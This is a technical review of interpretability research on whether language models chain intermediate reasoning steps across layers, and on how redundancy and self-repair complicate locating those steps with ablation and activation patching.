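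High values are also ambiguous. A later layer's output may change because the layer uses the missing result, because it compensates for the missing layer, or because its input has become unusual. To isolate direct dependence, the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without passing the change on to other layers. Strong effects were then sparse and often linked layers far apart. Some of these links look like induction heads, which need at least two layers. So these models carry out some computations over several layers, but it is less clear whether they use longer chains for harder problems.

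### Harder questions and the depth score

To test this, Csordás and colleagues summarized the importance of all layers in one number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured by how much skipping it affects later tokens. In a four-layer network with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. A model that needs later layers for longer computations should have a higher score on harder questions.

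The experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of steps, with 20 random examples per level. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps in either Llama or Qwen.

They also tested single prompts by replacing the stream at one token and one layer with an average stream, then checking whether the answer's probabilities changed. This shows how late in the network the model still uses information from that token. If a model works through a sum in steps, it should use the numbers for later steps at later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in an arithmetic prompt mattered until about the middle of the network. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but replacing the stream in the second half of the network again had little effect. Qwen models used the prompt until later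 layers than Llama did, but they didn't use the information for later steps any later than that for earlier steps.

I would expect a large shift in depth to show up even with 20 examples per level, but a small one could get lost.

 

The depth score would also miss a chain that starts and finishes at the position just before the answer, because it counts only effects on later tokens. If a model can't solve a four-step question in a single pass, there is no four-step computation to detect.

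### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. For each pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller model's, and measured the error relative to the length of the stream. If the deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

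Instead, layers in the small model best predicted layers at about the same relative depth in the large one. The researchers conclude that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. That is plausible for most of what the residual stream contains. But the error is measured over the whole stream, so a map can have a low error and still miss a short vector that holds an intermediate result. The evidence also comes from a single pair of models, because training the maps took 80 days on one graphics card.

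### Models trained on chains of facts

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer order. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain two, three or four of these facts. The model had to give the answer as its next token, without writing out any steps.

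With enough training examples, the models reached 100% accuracy on new combinations of facts, even in four-step questions. But four-step questions needed about 2 million training examples, a hundred times as many as two-step questions did.

Yao and colleagues then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify each person in the chain from the four-step model's stream at each layer and position. Only the last position before the answer held information about all four people. A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, so they also patched the stream at that position.

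In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the stream with one from another question whose chain differed in only one person. Suppose the original question leads from Jennifer to Robert to William, and the other leads from Jennifer to Emma to William. If the researchers copy the other question's stream while it holds Emma, the model continues from Emma instead of Robert and will usually go wrong. If they copy it after the next lookup, both streams hold William, so the answer stays the same. The effect of a patch therefore shows at which layers the model has found a person but not yet used the result.

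Patching the first person had its largest effect at layer 1 and little effect at later layers. Patching the second person mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and patching the third and fourth mattered at later layers still. The relation words ("instructor", "teacher") showed a similar delay, since patching the fourth step's relation still had an effect at layer 4. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama's arithmetic and did not find it.

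Shallower models had trouble with longer chains, as one would expect if each lookup takes up some depth. These are accuracies in per cent on a smaller version of the task:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Three steps | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Four steps | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Models with fewer layers also have fewer parameters, and the training data for each chain length was fixed at an amount known to be enough for 12 layers, so part of the difference may come from slower learning.

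They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers. For a model with $H$ heads per layer, a stream of width $d$ and numbers stored with $p$ bits, there are sets of relations for which answering $k$-step questions requires

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof counts how much information about the relations can reach the final positions. It assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the person the question starts from, and it is not known whether the bound holds without this assumption. The bound is also far too weak to explain the table, so the evidence that lookups happen one after another comes from the experiments. With 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, the bound's denominator is about 1.2 million, which would allow a single layer to handle a chain of a million steps.

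### Do the two studies conflict?

The findings are compatible because the two groups studied different models and asked different things. Yao and colleagues examined where each step takes effect in a model that demonstrably solves four-step questions in one pass. Csordás and colleagues used models trained on ordinary text to test whether harder questions shift the computation to later layers. Ordinary text probably contains far fewer exercises in chaining steps without writing them out than the 2 million that Yao and colleagues needed.

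Csordás and colleagues also found evidence that training makes a difference. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, repeated the test of how long each token matters, and found that all of the models used more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers and in models that were not also trained to predict the questions. These results come from inspecting four examples by hand, so they are suggestive at best. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, only the last one or two tokens before the answer showed any change.

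A transformer can carry out a computation step by step across its layers, and it will do so if training rewards it enough. Csordás and colleagues say that pretrained models don't break a problem into subproblems and combine the results, but this claim goes further than their measurements support. A model would also get a flat depth score if it chained two facts in its first half and then used the rest of its layers to refine the output.

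### Two-step questions in Llama and Pythia

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", since these may not require the intermediate step.

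They read the residual stream with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from one run into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. They looked for the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token. The table covers questions that the models answered correctly. The percentages show how often the method found the entity, and the layer numbers show the average layer where it first appeared.

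| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity found | At layer | Answer found | At layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

On average, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model. The answer appeared between 38% and 51% of the way through the layers, so both steps could fit into roughly the first half of the network. The MLP sublayers began to promote the predicted token directly much later, at layer 68 on average in Llama 3 70B. This is consistent with the finding that the second half mostly works on the output.

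The exact layers are less reliable than the order. The second run keeps computing after the vector is copied, so it may finish a lookup that the original run had not yet made at that layer. The averages for the bridge entity and the answer also come from partly different sets of questions. The bridge entity was sometimes readable at the last token too, but in three of the six models it first appeared there later, on average, than the answer. If the last token always received the bridge entity before looking up the answer, one would expect the bridge entity to appear first.

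Biran and colleagues tested whether the model uses the bridge entity by preventing the last token from attending to the end of the first step, in windows of seven layers, and checking whether the answer changed. They combined this test with two kinds of readout and found information passing between the two positions in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. A positive result from any one of the three methods was enough for a question to count, so the percentage doesn't show how often the blocked connection was necessary.

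Biran and colleagues then tested questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. Perhaps the model identifies John Lennon too late, after the layers that could look up his spouse have already run. If so, running those layers again with the later result should help. They took the vector at one position from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a new run. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

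This is decent evidence that some failures come from running out of suitable layers. But a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a question counted as corrected if any one pair worked, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. The extra layers might also help by refining a weak answer, regardless of the order of the steps. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average in failed questions than in correct ones, which supports the explanation that the model ran out of layers, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

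### Changing the intermediate step in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides stronger causal evidence, from much larger and more recent models. Its swap of "spider" for "ant" uses a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers compute how a small change in the stream affects the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. They multiply the result by the unembedding to get one direction per vocabulary token. Pushing the stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. A swap exchanges the amounts of two such directions in the stream and leaves the rest unchanged.

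The "spider" direction might contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly rather than an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate items or the answers, over different ranges of layers. If both swaps acted through the answer, they should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate items took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model uses "spider" before "8" is present.

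Another experiment shows that the relevant part of the stream can be small. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a vector for the intermediate item without the lens, by averaging the stream over other prompts that imply the same item. They split this vector into a part made up of a few lens directions, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials.

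A later layer in Llama could depend on an intermediate item even if the relative change in the layer's whole update is small. This could happen if most of the item's causal effect runs through a small fraction of its vector, and that vector is only part of the residual stream. The models differ, so this gives a reason to doubt the Llama results but does not correct them.

The researchers also followed a longer chain in Claude Opus 4.5, using the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate values are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. All three rose in the lens's ranking through the earlier part of the middle layers, but 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers report that activation patching confirmed this order. This is a single prompt, but two successive steps appear well into the second half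 of the network, where Csordás and colleagues found little sign of layers building on each other in Llama.

The studies may disagree partly because they tested models on different kinds of text. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a wide band of layers eliminated nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions, but impaired its prediction of ordinary text much less. Its GSM8K accuracy also fell less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Tests on written solutions may therefore find few chains of reasoning across layers, because each token requires only a short step from the text already written.

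### When the order of layers matters

The evidence that steps happen in order across layers is strongest when the model has to answer immediately, has no shortcut, and needs the result of the first lookup to begin the second. Under these conditions, patching in small trained models and the timing of swaps in Claude both show that the earlier step takes effect at lower layers. Readings from Llama and Pythia suggest the same order, but there is weaker evidence that these models use the information the researchers read from them.

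Even then, the steps don't divide the network into separate sections. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge entity and the answer first appeared fewer than four layers apart on average. Because this gap is so small, the layer ranges for the two steps very likely overlap across questions, and the layer that finds the answer to one question may still be working on the bridge entity in another. In the arithmetic example, all three values became more prominent together before they separated. When a late layer only adjusts the probabilities of the next token, its exact position seems to matter little, since the layers around it hardly use its output.

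Longer chains in pretrained models are the hardest case to judge. The depth score shows no evidence that longer chains extend further up the network, while the one arithmetic prompt in Claude suggests that they can. A fairer test than either would be to apply Yao and colleagues' patching design to three- and four-step questions that a large model reliably answers in one pass.

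## What each kind of evidence says about where an intermediate step happens

The statement that the step from webs to "spider" happens in a particular component can mean several things. This table separates four claims and gives the test that supports each one:

| Claim | Supporting test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Spider" is readable in the stream after the component | Decode the stream with a probe or a lens | An earlier layer may have written it, and later layers may not use it |
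| The component writes "spider" in the intact run | Measure how much its own output adds along the "spider" direction | Other components may write it too, and this one may only copy it from another position |
| The answer needs the component | Ablate it, or copy in its value from the honey run (noising) | A backup can hide the need, and a loss may have nothing to do with "spider" |
| The component suffices for the answer | Copy its value from the spider run into the honey run (denoising) | Earlier components may have done the work |

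The claim that the component writes "spider" is closest to what people usually mean when they say a step happens somewhere. Most experiments on heads and sublayers don't test this claim, because they measure effects on the logit of the final answer. The same calculation can measure effects on an internal target instead, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests using a neuron's activation or a probe's reading as the outcome of a patching experiment.

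Earlier work had traced how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. It didn't explain what produces that feature, because the search considered only effects on the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target. It found features in layer 0 that respond to particular numbers, some in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers in any order, and some in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences. This is a single example with hand-labelled features, but the method suits intermediate steps well. It would also let researchers use the self-repair formula to detect a repaired step, by ablating the component that writes "spider" and checking whether the residual stream contains "spider" again a few layers later.

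A component can be sufficient to restore the answer even if it comes after the intermediate step. In a toy example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Copying the neuron's value from a clean run into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that value already includes the information the head copied.

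### The same tests on four wirings

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, help the model to answer "8" on the spider prompt. Let $y$ be the resulting lead of "8" over "6". The components could work together in at least four ways:

- **Chain:** $a$ writes "spider" and $b$ turns it into "eight", so $b = a$ and $y = b$.
- **Duplicates:** both write "spider", and a later step uses the stronger copy, so $y = \max(a, b)$.
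- **Backup:** $y = a + b$, and $b$ stays at 0 unless $a$ is missing, in which case it becomes 1.
- **Counterweight:** $y = a + b$, and $b = -0.7a$.

In each case $a = 1$ on the spider prompt. On the honey prompt there is no "spider" to find or recover, so all the values are 0. Ablation sets a component to 0, which makes it the same as noising here. The table gives $y$ after each test:

| Test | Chain | Duplicates | Backup | Counterweight |
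|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ablate $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate $a$, freeze $b$ at its intact value | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Ablate $b$, freeze $a$ at its intact value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy clean $a$ into the honey run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Copy clean $b$ into the honey run | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

Ablating one component at a time would miss both duplicates, although each writes "spider" in the intact run. Denoising finds them because restoring either copy is enough to recover the answer.

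The dormant backup is harder to find. Ablating $b$ alone has no effect, and neither does copying its clean value, because that value is 0. Of the ablations, only removing $a$ and $b$ together reveals it. But all three ablations give the same results for duplicates as for a backup, so joint ablation doesn't distinguish between them. To distinguish them, we can freeze $b$ while ablating $a$. The answer survives if $b$ was already carrying "spider" and disappears if $b$ had to change in response to the ablation.

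It also helps to compare the loss from ablating both components with the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. In the chain, the joint loss is 1 smaller than the sum. It is 1 larger for duplicates and the backup, and 0.7 larger for the counterweight.

The joint loss from removing heads together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate losses. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the names by 0.28 and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, while removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. On the same task, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, paired the S-inhibition heads with the earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, the joint loss was smaller than the sum, as one would expect of a chain.

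However, a larger joint loss doesn't prove redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found one in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that suppresses the right name. Removing one S-inhibition head halved the harm done by head 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. This resembles the case in the counterweight column, where $b$ works against the answer only while $a$ is active.

### When noising and denoising disagree

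For $a$ in the duplicates column, denoising shows an effect of 1 and noising shows none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference an interaction, since it measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}) - (Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here the clean run uses the spider prompt and the corrupted run uses the honey prompt. The interaction for $a$ is 0 in the chain and for the counterweight, and −1 for duplicates and the backup. It is 0 whenever the effect of the component and the effect of everything that bypasses it add up. A linear counterweight therefore produces no interaction, even though it cancels 70% of the signal.

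The disagreement can be large in practice. On the names task, head 9.9, one of the three main name movers, has a denoising effect of 2.58 and a noising effect of 0.29. It ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising. (The documented circuit has 26 heads.)

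The choice of corrupted prompt explains why denoising misses these heads. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so there was no repetition to detect, and restoring one detecting head wasn't enough. The same can happen in the spider example. Suppose the answer needs both "spider" and the information that the question is about legs. If the corrupted prompt is "The colour of the animal that makes honey is", restoring either piece alone doesn't recover the answer because the other is still missing, even though corrupting either piece breaks the answer. With the original honey prompt, which also asks about legs, restoring "spider" is enough.

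The two tests agree more closely when the prompts are more similar. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the names task, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. But similar prompts can also hide parts of the mechanism. With swapped names, noising would rank all four induction heads below the top 26, including one that ranks second with unrelated names.

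Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. If these heads were redundant with the name movers, ablating one should do more harm once the name movers are gone. For three of the four, the harm changed by at most 0.02. One of them, head 9.0, is in the same layer as two of the three main name movers, so it can't read their output. For head 10.2, another documented backup, the harm grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The rise Gong and colleagues measured in the backups' combined direct effect therefore doesn't mean that each of these heads takes over.

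Whether a component is needed for the answer also depends on which other components are still active. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the documented circuit. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but shift it toward the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

### Searching for dormant backups

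Conditional co-ablation, the search method of Gong and colleagues, starts from a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows. It ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once without the primary heads, and scores the growth of the effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(v_{u \mid \text{primary heads removed}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(v_u\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar{v})^2\Big]$$

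Here $v_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit when head $u$ is ablated, $p_t$ is the token's probability in the intact model, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore a variance, so it is zero when the ablation raises all logits equally.

Suppose the intact model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "6" a probability of 0.1. If an ablation changes the lead of "8" by $d$, then $\mathcal{E} = 0.09\,d^2$. In the backup column, ablating $b$ has no effect while $a$ is intact but lowers the lead by 1 once $a$ is removed, so $b$ scores 0.09, as does a duplicate. The counterweight's effect disappears when $a$ is removed, so it scores −0.044 and the search wouldn't pick it. Because $d$ is squared, a high score also doesn't show whether a head has begun to help or to harm.

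Gong and colleagues' proof that the intact model can hide a backup uses a small example. Let

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after their removal. With $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating $b$ has no effect, and the derivative of $y$ with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. An irrelevant head with the same activation would give identical results. After the removal, $y = b$, and only the backup matters.

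The proof doesn't rule out all evidence in the intact model of which heads are backups. On the names task, backup heads attend to the right name even before any ablation. Ranking heads by this attention gave an AUC of 0.96 (the chance that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the best general-purpose score from the intact model reached 0.665. However, the attention measure only works if the researcher knows what kind of head to look for, and conditional co-ablation doesn't require that knowledge.

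With only 8 backups among 141 candidates, even an AUC of 0.941 leaves many false positives. On average, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether these eight heads complete the circuit. They measured how much removing the name movers reduces performance in the full model and in the circuit alone, with all other heads ablated. The difference, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

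But a small gap doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. The lowest gap, 0.18, came from a cruder ranking that uses only the ablation effect after the name movers are removed, and this ranking is much worse at finding the documented backups (AUC 0.758). In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. They describe this as a close match, but the difference seems large relative to the intact margin of 2.57.

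The method takes little compute. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one graphics card, whereas testing every pair of heads would require 523,776 joint ablations. A more serious limitation is that the method needs a starting set. One known name mover was enough for the names task, but if two components are exact duplicates, neither looks important by itself, so the researcher has nothing to start from.

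### Path patching, frozen normalization and graded interventions

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, while path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another. In the chain, changing only what $b$ receives from $a$ brings $y$ to 0. In the counterweight wiring, the same patch raises $y$ from 0.3 to 1, because $a$ still adds its full signal and $b$ no longer opposes it. Path patching is therefore the natural way to test whether a later component uses "spider" or only adjusts to it.

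Path patching takes many more runs, however. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads with one in an earlier layer than the other, before counting token positions. A path patch also doesn't show what information travels along the connection, so one head may depend on another for something other than "spider". And it gives different components inputs from different runs, a combination that may never occur naturally.

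Freezing the normalization at its values from the intact run adds almost no work, and it raised the AUC of Gong and colleagues' search from 0.941 to 0.983. But when a component is actually deleted, the model rescales its residual stream. Frozen normalization is therefore better for finding which components respond to a deletion, while an ordinary run is better for predicting how much harm the deletion does.

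Graded interventions, such as the dose experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, help establish whether a compensating component was already responding to the signal in the intact model, which joint ablation can't do. They need matched prompts, a known source of the signal and several runs for every component at every dose. They also rely on the model processing a value halfway between two natural ones as it would a natural value.

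### Is the original or the backup the cause?

Philosophers have discussed the same problem. In an example from Ned Hall, which Mueller applies to neural networks, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, each is enough to break the bottle, as with the duplicates. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. The simplest counterfactual test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so it fails to count her throw.

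The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of actual causation that handles the backup better. It lets us hold other facts as they actually were while we change the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was the cause. Freezing $b$ at its intact value while ablating $a$ is the same test, and in the backup column it brings $y$ to 0. So $a$ causes the answer in the intact run, and $b$ causes it in the run where $a$ is missing. A claim about where the model normally takes the step from webs to "spider" is about the intact run, so it should name the original, $a$.

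If $a$ and $b$ are duplicates, ablating $a$ while holding $b$ at its actual value leaves $y$ at 1. Only the two copies together are the cause, and the step has two locations. It isn't clear how often this happens. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated exact duplicates in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually adds something measurable.

The names task lies between these cases. The backup heads had a small causal effect on the answer in the intact run and a large one after ablation.

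Even if each step in a chain affects the next, the first step may not affect the last. Suppose one experiment shows that layer 10 affects a feature in layer 15, and another shows that this feature affects the answer. These results don't establish that layer 10 affects the answer. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Self-repair has the same structure: an ablation switches on a backup that produces the answer, but the model would also have given that answer without the ablation.

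Halpern gives conditions under which such chains of dependence hold from end to end. One set requires that the first event can bring about every possible value of the middle one, and that every causal route from the first event to the outcome passes through the middle one. Mueller thinks neurons and heads are unlikely to meet these conditions, because residual connections and parallel components provide routes around nearly any component. Testing the whole chain directly is safer, for example by changing layer 10 and checking whether the answer changes through the feature in layer 15.

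### Is localization hopeless?

Testing every combination of components is the only sure way to find every redundant cause, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that such exact methods are out of reach for current models. One could conclude that redundancy makes it impossible to locate any intermediate step.

One response is that the problem isn't special to language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that every science that intervenes on a complex system has to deal with overlapping causes. Neuroscientists, for example, debate how to interpret the effects of magnetic brain stimulation. This is a good reason to develop better controls rather than dismiss interventions altogether, but it doesn't show that the controls for language models are already good enough.

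Rushing and Nanda reply that self-repair is usually partial, and they argue that importance is heavy-tailed, meaning a few components matter far more than the rest. If one head contributes 3 logits and fifty others contribute 0.1 each, a 70% repair reduces the large head's visible effect to 0.9, which still stands out. This kind of error is tolerable in circuit analysis, where the goal is only to identify which components belong to the mechanism.

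They assert the heavy tail without measuring it, but the names task allows a rough check. The effect of head 9.9 is almost 90% smaller when measured by noising than by denoising, but it still ranks twelfth of 144 heads. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so at least one of them would drop out of a 26-head circuit. The reply therefore works better for the strongest components than for those in the middle.

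It also fails when repair is complete or overshoots, which Rushing and Nanda acknowledge can happen. A search for a drop in performance would then miss the component.

The reply has less support for intermediate steps. The evidence that repair is partial comes from direct effects on the output, and a component that writes "spider" may not have a direct effect. Nobody has established how completely a model restores such a step when the component that normally performs it is missing.

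A claim about a range of layers is easier to defend than a claim about a single component. Suppose one component writes "spider" at layer 10 and a duplicate writes it at layer 14. If we swap "spider" for "ant" in the stream just after layer 12, the component at layer 14 can still write "spider" from "webs". A swap after layer 14 changes both copies, so it works like intervening on all the earlier components together, and we don't need to know which ones they are. Repeating the swap at different depths shows by which layer the model has finished writing "spider" and from which layer it no longer uses it. This doesn't identify the components, but it tests whether the model takes the step and roughly where.

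### Localization and editing

One practical reason to locate knowledge is to change it. For example, researchers can edit a few of a model's weights to make it place the Colosseum in Paris. It seems natural to make the edit where the model recalls the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for such places with causal tracing, which adds noise to the prompt and then restores the original activations at one place at a time.

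According to Mueller, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the components such tests identify as most important are not the most effective places to edit. Mueller suggests that redundancy may be part of the reason, since tests of single components miss some of the causes. He raises this as a question and doesn't test it.

The wirings show how restoring a component and editing it can give different results. When $a$ and $b$ are duplicates, restoring $a$ is enough to bring back the answer "8", but an edit that only stops $a$ from writing "spider" leaves the answer unchanged because $b$ still writes it. An edit to the later step that reads both copies would work better. An edit can also succeed in a component that took no part in the original computation, as long as it pushes the output strongly enough towards "6". Whether an edit at layer 20 succeeds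 is therefore poor evidence of whether the step happens there.

The difference matters most when the aim is to remove knowledge. Gong and colleagues warn that a behaviour may appear to be gone while the model can still produce it by another route. An edit meant to remove the behaviour also has to disable this backup route, even if the route contributes nothing to the answer in the intact model.
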